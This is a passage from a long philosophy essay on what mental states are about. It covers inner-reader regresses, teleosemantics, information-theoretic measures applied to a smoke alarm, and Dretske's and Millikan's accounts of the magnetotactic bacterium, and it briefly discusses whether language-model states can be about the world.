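One reply accepts that something must use a state but denies that using it requires understanding it. The muscles of a toad's tongue contract when a nerve signal reaches them. They use the signal in the sense that it controls what they do, but they need no state about the signal, just as a gas valve needs no state about the current that opens it. Ryle mentions people who can find their way around their home parish but could neither draw a map of it nor follow one. He is illustrating how people can use concepts whose rules they can't describe, but the example fits here too,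 because whatever guides these people does so without their reading it.

In *Get Real*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) gives examples of information that nothing uses. A camera obscura is a dark room in which light from a pinhole casts an image of the outdoors on the opposite wall. He notes that the image contains detailed information about a person walking past, but the room doesn't see the person. A camcorder doesn't see either, though he thinks one that is recording is a step towards seeing, because it keeps some of the information for later use. He also criticises a comparison between experience and a computer's screen display. The display exists to present material to a user, whereas the theory he is discussing treats experience as the final stage, with no further user inside.

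A regress can also end because a condition that held at the early steps stops holding. Gratton discusses a puzzle from William Poundstone about a map of the United States half as wide as the country. Such a map would itself be a landmark, so it should appear on the map, as should the map on that map, and so on. But each step depends on the latest map being a significant geographical feature, and after twenty halvings a map more than two thousand kilometres wide has shrunk to about two metres. The regress of inner readers may end in a similar way. The part of a brain that controls a whole hunt has a more complicated job than the part that aims the tongue, and a single muscle fibre's job is so simple that nobody is tempted to say the fibre understands its instructions.

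Some philosophers doubt that psychology can escape Ryle so easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor conceded in 1975 that he was "in trouble" if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to what Ryle considered conceptual questions. Fodor worked hard on a response, but Julia Tanney has argued that it fails.

The reply also needs an account of which uses give a state content. If a valve's use of a current is enough to give the current content, then almost everything that drives a mechanism has content. And use by the tongue muscles can't by itself settle whether R is about a worm or about a pattern on the retina, because the muscles contract in the same way in either case.

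### Machines that respect meanings

Haugeland shows in more detail how a mechanism that contains no reader could treat its internal states as their meanings require. He begins with formal systems, which are like games. The rules specify the tokens, the starting position and the legal moves, and nothing outside the game affects which moves are legal. A computer is a device that makes such moves automatically.

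The tokens of a formal system can also have an interpretation, which assigns them meanings. Features the rules deal with, such as the shape and order of the tokens, are *syntactic*, while features that depend on the interpretation, such as truth, are *semantic*. In algebra, the rule for subtracting the same term from both sides of an equation applies only to the written symbols. But if the original equation is true, the new one is too, whatever numbers the letters stand for. A machine that starts with true statements and follows only rules of this kind will produce only true statements, although no part of it uses their meanings. Haugeland calls such a machine a semantic engine, a term he credits to Dennett.

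An objector may say that this only moves the reader from inside the system to outside it, since somebody still has to supply the interpretation. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings made from fifteen arithmetical symbols, including "= 5 = 1 ÷", which is gibberish on the usual reading. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the usual meanings among the symbols, and most of them give nonsense too. One of his schemes translates the string as 9 ÷ 9 = 8, which is false. Another translates it as 1 + 1 = 2 and makes all the other sample strings true as well. Using this scheme, someone who knows arithmetic can predict how the machine will complete an unfinished string. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the reader had merely invented the scheme, so it is more natural to say that the reader has discovered a pattern in what the machine does.

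If the machine has sensors, its reports should usually be correct. Suppose it produces a certain token whenever a rabbit runs by. An interpretation on which the token means a flaming giraffe is probably defective, as Haugeland says. But reading the token as *rabbit-shaped pattern on the sensor* makes the reports correct at least as often as reading it as *rabbit* does, because a photograph of a rabbit might produce the token too. The machine's later behaviour may support the *rabbit* reading, since it would make little sense to chase a pattern on one's own sensor. Haugeland relies throughout on the idea of making sense, though he knows of no satisfactory philosophical account of it.

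### What a process optimized the state to reflect

In Demski's version of teleosemantics, a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. This removes the need for a reader, because a process can optimize a symbol without understanding it.

He considers the simpler view that a map corresponds to its territory whether or not anyone reads it. He replies that correspondence is too easy to find, since many things match by accident without being about one another. False beliefs are a further problem because they don't match the world but still have meaning. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks she is in London may have a detailed mental map of her surroundings that is entirely wrong. One could say that her many accurate beliefs from earlier years fix the meaning of the rest, but then the meaning of each belief would depend on all the others.

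Correspondence also runs in both directions. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, is symmetric, so I(M; T) = I(T; M) for a map M and a town T. Yet the map is about the town and not the reverse. Demski's explanation is that the map-maker changed the map to fit the town. Blueprints are an awkward case for this explanation, since builders change a house to fit the drawing, but the house isn't about the drawing. Demski could adapt the account of lies he proposes in a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. A liar who says that the sun is green today hasn't chosen the sentence for its accuracy, but the sentence keeps its meaning because the whole linguistic community works to keep words matched to things. Drawing conventions might give the lines of a blueprint their meaning in the same way.

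Whether this account favours the distal condition depends on how the optimizing works. A cartographer who draws a town from aerial photographs makes her map fit the town by making it fit the photographs, so she seems to have optimized it to reflect both. But if the lens has distorted the edges of a photograph and she corrects for this, the map fits the town better and the photograph worse, which is evidence that the town was her target. In a simple animal, natural selection may never have made such a correction, because the right retinal image and the prey nearly always occurred together. In that case, the account gives no clear reason to prefer the prey over the image.

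"Optimized" also has two senses, which *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes. Something is *historically optimized* if an optimizing process, such as a person's work or natural selection, shaped it. It is *structurally optimized* if the hypothesis that it serves a purpose predicts its features well, whatever its past. The difference matters for Swampman, an imaginary man who forms by chance in a swamp and is physically identical to an ordinary person. His thoughts have no content when he first appears if content requires historical optimization, but they have the same content as an ordinary person's if structural optimization is enough.

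Structural optimization also has the odd consequence that an accidental pattern can mean something. In a large enough universe, drifting gas particles will at some point spell out "1+1=2", and the hypothesis that they form a message predicts the arrangement of that patch of gas very well. Demski regards the question as a choice between two reasonable notions. He adds that Swampman's thoughts might gain content even on the historical view, since Swampman's brain would soon start to correct them as he looked around.

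James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, wants to attribute content to Swampman but not to the gas. He requires one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it, both of which Swampman has and the gas lacks. But he admits that if a system has no history, it may be unclear which of several using mechanisms a state is for.

Structural optimization could also reintroduce a version of the inner reader. If the hypothesis has to be useful to somebody, content depends on a predictor who already has thoughts. A defender can avoid this by saying that the hypothesis would predict the system well even if nobody ever framed it, just as the strings from Haugeland's machine would fit arithmetic even if nobody noticed.

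### Purposes that come from other purposes

Historical optimization raises another regress, about purposes. A hammer is for driving nails because the people who made it had that aim. Demski describes a longer chain, in which gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's numerical settings during training) optimized a language model, people optimized gradient descent, and natural selection optimized people. If every purpose derives from an earlier one, the chain never ends.

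This is the inheritance premise again, and natural selection is a counterexample to it. Toads with better prey detectors left more offspring, and on selected-effects theories that is enough to give the detectors a function, even though selection had no purpose of its own to pass on.

Demski is puzzled that *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander's book on teleosemantics, credits humans with original intentionality, or underived aboutness, even though natural selection gave them their purposes. A commenter on his post calls aboutness *original* if no other aboutness brought it into existence, and *intrinsic* if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Natural selection isn't about anything, so human thoughts can have original aboutness even though selection produced human brains. Demski suspects that the contrast between original and derived purposes is the wrong way to compare people with hammers.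 He also thinks structural optimization avoids the regress, since chance could produce weak optimizing processes that then select for stronger ones.

### Text or what the text describes

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, so the distality problem also arises for it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them. On this view, a model may capture patterns in text without understanding what the text describes.

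Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), draw on theories of function to argue that some language models' states can be about the world. Developers often train a model further on human judgements of its answers. If those judgements favour true answers, this training can select internal states for matching the world, not just for predicting text.

A model reaches the world only through text, but that doesn't show that its internal states are only about text, just as the cartographer's use of photographs doesn't show that her map is about photographs. However, prediction directly rewards a fit with the text, and it rewards a fit with the world only where that improves the predictions. On Demski's account, some internal states could therefore be about the world and others only about the text.

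### Only local causes

Even without an inner reader, a brain might seem unable to respond to meaning. In *overview of my work in philosophy*, Dennett describes a conclusion he first published in 1969, that brains can only "approximate the responsivity to meanings" that people take for granted in everyday talk about minds. On his account, a brain at any moment does what its local, mechanical circumstances cause it to do, whatever its states mean. Over the long run, however, evolution can design brains that reliably do what is right given those meanings. He calls the brain a syntactic engine that mimics the competence of a semantic engine. He has compared a genuine semantic engine, which would respond to meanings directly, to a perpetual motion machine, because he considers both physically impossible.

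Haugeland, by contrast, thinks semantic engines are possible and calls their discovery the basic inspiration of cognitive science. The disagreement is mostly verbal, because his semantic engines follow syntactic rules that happen to respect an interpretation, and Dennett would presumably call them syntactic engines that mimic semantic ones.

Dennett's argument resembles the objection to the thermostat. The metal strip bends because of what happens at its own surface, whatever the temperature in the rest of the room, though its manufacturer can make it bend at the right times very reliably. If dependence on local causes shows that a brain only approximates responding to meaning, it also shows that a thermostat only approximates responding to room temperature. Someone could accept this, since a match held near the strip does make the thermostat go wrong, but then "approximates" only means that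 the device is fallible. It doesn't help to add that the brain never responds to meaning *directly*, because nothing responds directly to a distant temperature either.

*It Is What You Think*, a paper on how thoughts cause behaviour, describes a related worry that a mental event's intentional properties, which concern what it is about, might not count as causes of the behaviour it produces. The reason is that the event's neurological or syntactic properties are closest to that behaviour in space and time. If closeness is the only reason, the worry relies on the replacement rule again. That rule would also exclude the properties of the brain event, because a muscle contraction is even closer to the behaviour.

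### Meaning is not a link in the chain

Room temperature is an earlier link in the causal chain, so opening a window cools the air, then the strip, and starts the furnace. A change of meaning doesn't work like this, so the analogy with temperature is limited. Suppose a sorting machine opens a gate whenever its scanner detects the letters G-I-F-T, which spell the English word for a present and the German word for poison. The gate opens whichever language the label's writer was using, because the ink is the same. Swampman is a similar case. If content requires historical optimization, his brain states at first have no content, yet he behaves just as an ordinary person with the same brain would.

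So Dennett's claim has support that the objection to the thermostat lacks. But a toad can still respond to worms, because a worm is an earlier link in the chain, and without it the toad wouldn't normally snap. The fact that R is *about* worms is a relation between R and worms, and on historical theories it also depends on R's past. Parity with the thermostat supports the claim that the toad responds to the thing R is about, but not the claim that it responds to the fact that R has that content.

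Meaning might still help to explain behaviour without being a link in the causal chain. In Dennett's fable *Two Black Boxes* (1992), scientists study a box that sends strings of bits to a second box, where some strings turn on a red light and others a green one. They trace the strings through the computer in the second box and find billions of ordinary operations, but can't tell what the strings for each colour have in common. In fact, the strings for one colour express truths and those for the other express falsehoods. Knowing whether a new string is true lets the scientists predict which light will come on, even though truth isn't an extra operation in the computer. The prediction depends on the computer's stored information, so it may fail if the world changes and that information isn't updated.

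In the toad's case, the comparable explanation is historical. Ancestral toads that snapped when R occurred got food because a worm was usually there. This helps explain why R now triggers the snap, even though those past worms affect the toad's tongue only through its inherited wiring. Dretske explains in a similar way why a manufacturer put a bimetallic strip in a furnace switch.

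## The smoke alarm: why measures of information favour the nearer cause

Some philosophers try to explain content using statistics alone, without appealing to history. A smoke alarm sounds much more often when there is a fire than when there isn't, so perhaps a state is about whatever it is most closely correlated with. But the sound is also correlated with the smoke and with the current in the alarm's sensor, so a theory of this kind has to compare those correlations with the one between the sound and the fire.

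### Four links and three scores

The standard tool for such a comparison is mutual information, the measure of reduced uncertainty that came up with Demski's maps. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))],

where the sum covers every combination of a value x of X and a value y of Y. If X and Y are independent, P(x, y) equals P(x) P(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero too. The unit is the bit, which is what someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss.

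Suppose a fire is present half the time, which is absurd for a house but keeps the arithmetic simple. Smoke mismatches fire 10% of the time, because toast burns or a clean flame gives off little smoke. The sensor's current mismatches the smoke 5% of the time, and the alarm mismatches the current 1% of the time. The errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. Each link is then present half the time, and the formula reduces to

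I = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

Here e is the rate at which two links mismatch, and H(e) is the uncertainty that remains about one when the other is known.

For the alarm and the current, e is 0.01. The alarm fails to match the smoke only if exactly one of the two steps between them goes wrong, since two errors cancel. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059. The same calculation for fire gives 0.10 × 0.941 + 0.90 × 0.059 = 0.1472.

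| Link | Mismatch with the alarm | Remaining uncertainty | Shared with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 14.72% | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Smoke | 5.9% | 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Current | 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

If a state is about whatever it shares the most information with, the alarm is about the current in its own sensor. But suppose there is a relay between the current and the horn, and the 1% error divides into about half a percent on each side of it. The alarm then shares about 0.95 bits with the relay, which is more than it shares with the current, so by the same rule it is about the relay. This is the regress in numbers. The alarm even shares a full bit with itself, so the theory also needs a rule that a state can only be about its causes.

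### Why the fire can't win

The order in the table doesn't depend on the error rates. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, applies to any chain in which each link depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. In such a chain, no later link can carry more information about an earlier one than the links between them do. Because mutual information is symmetric, the theorem also holds in the other direction. With A for the alarm, F for fire, S for smoke and C for current,

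I(A; F) ≤ I(A; S) ≤ I(A; C).

The proof adds up in two ways the information that smoke and current jointly carry about the alarm:

I(A; C) + I(A; S | C) = I(A; S) + I(A; C | S).

The term I(A; S | C) is the information the smoke adds about the alarm once the current is known. It is zero because the current screens off the smoke from the alarm. I(A; C | S) can't be negative, so I(A; C) is at least as large as I(A; S).

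A better detector would therefore help the fire only to draw level. If smoke always accompanied fire and the current always matched the smoke, all three would tie. Dretske's strict definition of information admits only perfect connections of this kind, so it doesn't rank the links. Once a theory allows for noise and looks for the best score, the fire can at most tie with the current. (The theorem compares whole links in one chain, so a distal condition can still beat each of several alternative signals taken singly, as a later case shows.)

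Dretske objects to such measures for a different reason. Mutual information is an average over all the occasions when the alarm sounds or stays silent, but the content of a signal can't be averaged. If one message is about a grandmother's stroke and another is about a daughter's engagement, we can average the amounts of information in them but not their contents. On this view, 0.40 bits is an amount of information about fire and doesn't give the alarm a content.

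That is a good reason not to identify content with a number of bits, but it doesn't rescue the fire, because probabilities for single events put the links in the same order. The alarm sounds with probability 0.99 when the current is on, 0.941 when there is smoke and 0.853 when there is fire. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, use an equation that explains why:

P(A | S) − P(A) = [P(A | C) − P(A)] × [P(C | S) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)].

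The current raises the alarm's probability by 0.49, from 0.50 to 0.99. The smoke raises the current's probability by 0.45 out of a possible 0.50, a fraction of 0.9, so it raises the alarm's probability by only 0.9 × 0.49, or 0.441. This fraction is below 1 whenever the smoke doesn't guarantee the current, so the effect shrinks as we move back along the chain.

### Theories that look for the strongest connection

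Artiga and Sebastián raise this problem for three theories that use statistics to determine what brain states represent. All three drop Dretske's requirement that a state make certain what it represents, which left no room for error. But if a state represented everything it made more probable, activity in the eye's light receptors would represent photons and sunshine, but also that the person is awake and that the shops are open. To avoid this, the theories count a state as representing only what it has the strongest statistical connection with.

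In Chris Eliasmith's theory, a neural response represents the set of causally related events that has the highest statistical dependence with it across all stimulus conditions. For Marius Usher, a state represents dogs if nothing makes the state more likely than dogs do, and if no other state makes the presence of a dog more likely. The second requirement excludes a state that responds to mammals in general, even if dogs activate it best. Robert Rupert uses only the first requirement and limits what a state can represent to natural kinds, such as biological species.

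Artiga and Sebastián test these theories on the fusiform face area, a brain region that scientists usually take to represent faces. Its cells may correlate better with faces than with anything else outside the body, but they will normally correlate even better with activity in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing. The theories therefore imply that the cells represent other neurons. Even if we exclude neurons, the cells correlate at least as well with face-looking things as with faces, and better still with the features by which the brain detects face-looking things. Usher's second comparison can't solve this problem of rival causes, because it ranks rival states.

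Rupert's restriction leads to a dilemma. If photons or types of early visual activity are natural kinds, measures of information still favour them over more distant causes. If they aren't, no state can represent them, although people plainly think about photons. Artiga and Sebastián expect the first result, because Rupert accepts any kind that is useful in a successful science, provided that science doesn't deal in mental content.

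Eliasmith adds a rule that a state can't represent something if an internal computation connects the two and accounts for their correlation. Many philosophers define computations as operations on representations, so the rule may presuppose what it should explain. It also doesn't rule out photons or face-looking things, since they are outside the brain. And it excludes too much, because some brain states seem to represent other states of the brain or body. For example, a person who notices that she believes something has a thought about a thought. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that recent informational theories can't accommodate such states, which help to explain many cognitive abilities.

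According to Artiga and Sebastián, these theories need a notion such as function, because a state could correlate best with a nearby feature and still have the function of representing something further away. They admit that if content regularly goes against the correlations, it is unclear what correlation contributes to a theory of content. They also leave open how function would determine whether a state represents the nearer or the more distant feature, the same difficulty that arose with the toad's worm and the light it reflects.

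### Reversing the probability

Roche and Sober think the claims about the face area are plausible but object that Artiga and Sebastián only assert them. They survey eight simple ways of deriving content from probabilities, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of these. Some allow a state to be about something outside the body and some avoid the disjunction problem, but none does both. In the disjunction problem, the alarm's content becomes *fire or burnt toast* instead of *fire*, so the alarm is never wrong.

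The only simple theory that can favour a distal cause compares the probability of each cause given the state, rather than the probability of the state given each cause. Suppose a fire burns in a smithy 80% of the time. The sensor's current is on half the time the fire is burning and never otherwise. A faulty alarm sounds whenever the current is on and half the time when it is off. When the alarm sounds, the probability of fire is about 86% and the probability of current is only about 57%, so the fire is the content according to this theory.

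The fire ranks first here mostly because fires are common in a smithy. The sound raises the probability of a fire by only six points, but it raises the probability of the current by seventeen. Artiga and Sebastián use a case of mimicry to show why content should not depend on how common things are. Droneflies are harmless but look like honeybees. If a predator's brain state responds to 60% of each, and droneflies are 60% of the insects it meets, then most of its responses are to droneflies. Yet the predator avoids the insects that trigger the state, which makes sense only if the state means something like *bee*. If content depended on how common each insect is, someone could change what the state means by killing some bees, which would be odd.

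This theory also fails on disjunctions, since *fire or burnt toast* can't be less probable than *fire*. Roche and Sober found a formula that passes both their tests. It subtracts the square of a condition's initial probability from the square of its probability given the state. They don't recommend it, because there is no evident reason to use squares rather than cubes, and it fails a stricter test in which fire and burnt toast each make the alarm more likely. They conclude that the search for a purely probabilistic theory should continue. An ad hoc formula is weak grounds for optimism, but it shows that the failure of the familiar measures doesn't prove that every statistical theory must fail.

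### Several contents at once

All these theories assume that a state represents only one link in the causal chain. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, rejects a similar assumption in arguing against Neander's view that a perceptual state represents what it has the function of being caused by. A barometer's needle carries information about a coming storm, although the storm doesn't move it. Collier therefore proposes that a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with. The toad's perceptual state would then represent both a wormlike moving shape and prey, although only the shape triggers the relevant brain cells.

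Neander would count the double result as a failure to settle the content. Collier replies that the two contents explain different things. *Wormlike* explains how the visual circuit sorts its inputs, and *prey* explains why snapping is appropriate. A state can have two contents without being indeterminate. Similarly, a host who says that some guests came also implies that some didn't, but that doesn't make the word "some" indeterminate.

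We could say the same of the alarm. A technician who wants to know why the horn failed cares about the current, a designer choosing a sensor cares about smoke, and a family leaving the house cares about fire. If burnt toast sets off the alarm, it correctly indicates smoke but falsely indicates a fire.

This answers an objector who says that the alarm is about its current *and not* about fire. A higher score for the current no longer rules out the fire, just as an intermediate link didn't stop the thermostat from responding to the room. But it concedes the point to an objector who asks what singles out the fire, because nothing does. The family's interest in fires also explains why *people* treat the alarm as being about fire, and would explain this even if the alarm had no content of its own. The technician needs to know only that the current drives the horn, and can repair the alarm without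 deciding what the sound is about.

For Collier, a description's usefulness in explanation isn't enough to give a state a further content; the state's link to action also matters. Sensitivity to red may have helped our primate ancestors find ripe fruit, which would help explain why people have it, but Collier accepts for the sake of argument that the human cells that detect red don't represent fruit. Collier suggests that these cells differ from the toad's because the toad's feed straight into the control of prey-catching, whereas seeing red leads to no particular action.

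Collier also does not apply the double-content reply to the pattern of light between the worm and the toad, the case that matters most for the regress. Collier treats the light as one of Dretske's channel conditions, the background that must stay fixed for a signal to get through, and adds that no biologist would gain anything by including it in a model of how the circuit evolved. Neander instead excludes the light by appealing to an asymmetry between means and ends, discussed with the toad below.

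In a smoke alarm, intact wiring is a channel condition, but the current changes with the smoke and carries the signal, so it isn't a background condition. The same is true of the pattern of light on the toad's retina, which changes with the worm. Biologists' interests give us no reason to exclude the pattern either, since an account of how the toad's visual circuit works starts from the stimulation of the retina. If we attribute a content because it explains how the circuit sorts its inputs, we have as much reason to attribute *pattern on the retina* as *wormlike*.

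## The magnetic bacterium: one sensor and no agreed answer

The smoke alarm's state correlates more closely with the current than with the fire. A state's function might still tie its content to the more distant condition, and in 1986 Dretske tried this idea on a bacterium that swims along the Earth's magnetic field. He was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", an error by an organism that nobody had designed and whose states nobody had to interpret. He concluded that the bacterium wasn't a clear example. Millikan reached a different answer about the same bacterium by looking at how it uses the state.

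### A compass that turns the cell

The bacterium makes small pockets from its inner membrane and fills them with crystals of a magnetic iron mineral such as magnetite. Protein filaments hold these pockets, called magnetosomes, in a line, according to Caltech's *Magnetotaxis*. The crystals are each only about fifty nanometres across, but their magnetism adds up along the line. The chain works like a compass needle fixed inside the cell. It passively turns the whole bacterium to line up with the magnetic field, and the bacterium then swims along the field, as analytica-world's *How the internal compass is constructed in magnetotactic bacteria* describes.

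Richard Blakemore, then a graduate student in Massachusetts, reported magnetic bacteria in *Science* in 1975. According to the online magazine Strange Horizons, the cells under his microscope kept swimming north until he brought a magnet near, and then hundreds swerved away from it together.

Swimming north helps these cells because the field in the northern hemisphere dips downwards towards the north, so a cell that follows it descends towards the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains. Oxygen enters the water from the air and is scarce in the mud, and most of these bacteria need little or none of it. South of the equator the field dips towards the south. Hussain notes that the bacteria there swim south, so they descend too. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere would follow the field north and upwards, into water with enough oxygen to kill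 it. A bar magnet in the right position can have the same effect in the northern hemisphere.

### Real bacteria are less simple

Many magnetic bacteria live at the boundary between oxygenated and oxygen-free water, which may lie well above the mud. Many also sense oxygen directly and adjust their swimming to it. Biologists call this combination of magnetic alignment and oxygen sensing magneto-aerotaxis. The magnets give such a cell a line to swim along, and its oxygen sense affects which way it goes along that line and when it turns back. Philosophers usually describe a bacterium that has only its magnets to go by and needs only to reach the bottom, and neither part of that description fits the real organisms very well.

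In 2006, Sheri Simmons, Dennis Bazylinski and Katrina Edwards reported south-seeking bacteria in the northern hemisphere. If magnets alone guided these cells, they would swim up towards the oxygen, which would make their ancestors' survival hard to explain. So the simple account can't be true of every magnetic bacterium.

Magnetosomes may not have begun as a compass. *Expanding magnetic organelle biogenesis in the domain Bacteria* lists a second function with experimental support, neutralising reactive oxygen species (harmful molecules that form from oxygen). The McGill Bioengineering Hyperbook presents this as the magnetic particles' original role. The crystals' original role matters less to the philosophical example than the function of the chain, because the state in question is the chain's direction. Crystals turn the cell effectively only when they lie in a line, which is good evidence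 that selection favoured the line for orientation, whatever it first favoured the crystals for.

Direct oxygen sensing matters more, because if a bar magnet led a real cell upwards, the cell might turn back when the oxygen rose, and the fatal trip in the philosophers' example might never happen. The direction of the cell's chain might mean only that oxygen rises or falls along that line, not that it falls straight ahead. But this changes only the most distant candidate for the content. We can still ask whether the chain's direction is about the oxygen or the field, because the oxygen sense doesn't turn the chain. So the simple bacterium is still a fair thought experiment about a system with one sensor, and the rest of the discussion is about it.

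### Four candidate contents

The chain might represent the direction it points in as the direction of the magnetic pull on the chain, of north in the local field, of the Earth's magnetic north, or of oxygen-poor water. We can distinguish these contents by considering four mishaps that could happen to a northern bacterium.

| Content: "this is the direction of..." | A grain of sand turns the cell aside | A strong magnetic pulse has reversed the chain's poles | A bar magnet leads the cell upwards | Someone moves the cell to the southern hemisphere |
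|---|---|---|---|---|
| the pull on the chain | Mistaken | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| north in the local field | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| the Earth's magnetic north | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| oxygen-poor water | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Unlike the curvature of the thermostat's strip, even the first content allows some error, but only when something overpowers the magnets. Both trips into oxygen are mistakes only under the last content.

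Oxygen-poor water also differs from the other candidates because it doesn't cause the chain's direction. DeLancey makes this point about Millikan's discussion in the lecture notes *PHL471*. The field turns the chain, and the oxygen has no effect on the field. If someone bubbled air through the mud until it was full of oxygen, the chain would still point toward the mud.

This limits the parity reply. A thermostat responds to the room through the room's effects, so opening a window makes a difference to it. But changing the oxygen doesn't change the direction of the chain, so an objector is right to say that the simple bacterium responds to the field and not to oxygen. This argument doesn't use the replacement rule, and it doesn't support the further claim that the bacterium responds to the pull on its magnets and not to the field.

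The chain's direction could still be *about* oxygen if a state can be about something that doesn't cause it. Dretske's notion of indication allows this, because one thing can indicate another without being its effect, as long as the connection between them is not a coincidence. The connection may hold only locally. In an example of his, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and the sound would no longer indicate a visitor. Similarly, a chain that points north indicates oxygen-poor water in the northern hemisphere but not in the southern.

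### Why Dretske found no clear mistake

Dretske's starting idea was that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating. As Feser (2010) explains, this seems to allow for error. If the chain has the function of indicating oxygen-free water, its direction means that such water lies that way, even when a bar magnet has disoriented the cell. Feser reports that Dretske saw two problems with the idea. It isn't obvious how to extend it to things an organism has no biological need to detect, though Dretske thought this might be possible. He was more worried that biological functions are themselves indeterminate.

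We can describe the chain's function as indicating oxygen-free water or as indicating the direction of the local field. On the second description, the chain near the bar magnet is working perfectly, and the cell dies because the field no longer points toward oxygen-free water. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* quotes Dretske's conclusion that at this level there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

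His reason is that the bacterium has only one channel. Its chain can indicate oxygen-poor water only by indicating the magnetic field, so whenever an ancestor benefited from its chain indicating the water, the chain was also indicating the field. Selection for indicating the water was therefore also selection for indicating the field. A second sensor wouldn't be enough. If the bacterium could also detect oxygen-poor water by its darkness, we could still say that its internal state had the function of indicating *magnetic north or reduced light*. Dretske's own solution requires an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing.

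Dretske's verdict helps the regress objector less than it seems to. He claims that nothing settles whether the chain's direction is about the field or the water. His reasoning also extends to the pull on the chain's crystals, since the chain indicates the field only through that pull. To conclude from this that the content must be the nearest candidate, the objector needs an additional premise, and the replacement rule is the obvious one.

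Dretske's demand for certainty does support the nearer candidates, though. Selection can't favour a chain for indicating oxygen-poor water unless some chains did indicate it, and by this standard none did unless *every* such chain in that time and place pointed towards it. That is hard to believe of a pond where currents tumble cells about and the mud sometimes contains oxygen. Dretske could count such disturbances as failures of the background conditions he holds fixed, but then he needs a way to specify those conditions without simply excluding every counterexample. The chain aligned with the local field more reliably than it pointed towards oxygen-poor water, so it more easily meets a strict standard for indicating the field.

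### What the swimming machinery needs

Millikan's account doesn't need a perfect connection. In a passage in *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007), she advises readers to focus on the systems that react to the magnetosome. On her theory, every representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which uses it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that selection or learning has shaped the two to cooperate, so each normally depends on the other to do its job. In the bacterium, the producer is the magnetic chain and the consumer is the machinery that propels the cell.

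The producer and consumer can also be whole animals. A beaver that notices danger splashes its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Millikan works out what the splash means from the job the diving does, which is to get beavers away from danger. She looks at the past occasions when diving did this job and so helped such behaviour to persist. For the diving to work on those occasions, each splash had to correspond to danger at its own place and time. A splash at another place or time would mean danger at that place and time, so Millikan treats the signals as a set, with a rule that maps each one to its own condition.

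The same procedure works for the bacterium. The function of the swimming machinery is to bring the cell to water with little oxygen. When ancestral cells survived by swimming along their chains, the chains pointed towards such water. So a chain that points in direction *d* at time *t* has the content *oxygen-poor water lies in direction d at t*. The ancestral chains need not have pointed the right way always, or even usually, as long as they did so often enough for swimming along them to help the cells survive.

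This answer favours the water over the field because the benefit of swimming depends on how much oxygen the water ahead contains. Suppose an ancestral cell followed the field down into mud that happened to be full of oxygen. It died, although its chain matched the field. Suppose another cell was where buried iron had cancelled the field, but it happened to be pointing downwards and swam to safety in low-oxygen water. Matching the field was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the swimming to help.

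### Does the user need the pull as well?

A critic can object that these cells were exceptions. Bacteria generally reached safety because the magnetic field turned their chains of magnets, so the content may include the pull on the chain as well as the water, just as the content in the frog's case may include the retinal image.

Millikan's critics have asked why a frog's state doesn't also represent the oxygen in the air or the strength of gravity, since the frog needs both to feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply that several interpreters offer on her behalf, which is to count only the conditions specific to the state, those that aren't needed and don't normally hold when the state is absent. This excludes gravity, which is the same whether or not the frog has seen a fly. But the magnetic pull on the bacterium's chain changes direction whenever the chain does, so it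 is specific to the chain's direction and the reply can't exclude it.

Artiga gives a better reply in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. He agrees that anything leading to the state helps, in some sense, to explain the user's success. But to find the content, he says, we should hold the state fixed and ask what else explained the success. Once the chain points downwards, swimming that way will help if there is little oxygen below, no matter what turned the chain. The magnetic field explains why chains tended to point towards low-oxygen water. The low oxygen explains why it helped to swim where they pointed, and only this explanation is about what the user does with the state.

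The bacterium complicates this reply because the field keeps acting on its magnets while it swims. Collisions with water molecules constantly knock the cell off course, and the field keeps pulling it back. So even if we hold fixed the direction the chain points at noon, the cell still needs the field a few seconds later. Artiga's method can handle this if we treat the chain's direction at each moment as a separate state and hold the whole series fixed, since the continuing pull then matters only because it produces the later states. But this relies on dividing the journey into short stretches, each with its own state and its own small task for the swimming machinery.

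It is also unclear why we should hold the state fixed. If we fixed the field instead and asked what else explained the cell's survival, we would have to mention the direction of the chain. Millikan can answer that her theory is about what a state contributes to its user, and the user begins from the state. But that justifies holding the state fixed only if content depends on use, which Dretske and Neander deny. Artiga's reply therefore shows that Millikan's theory can exclude the nearer links, but not whether Dretske's and Neander's theories can.

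### Too rich a content for a bacterium

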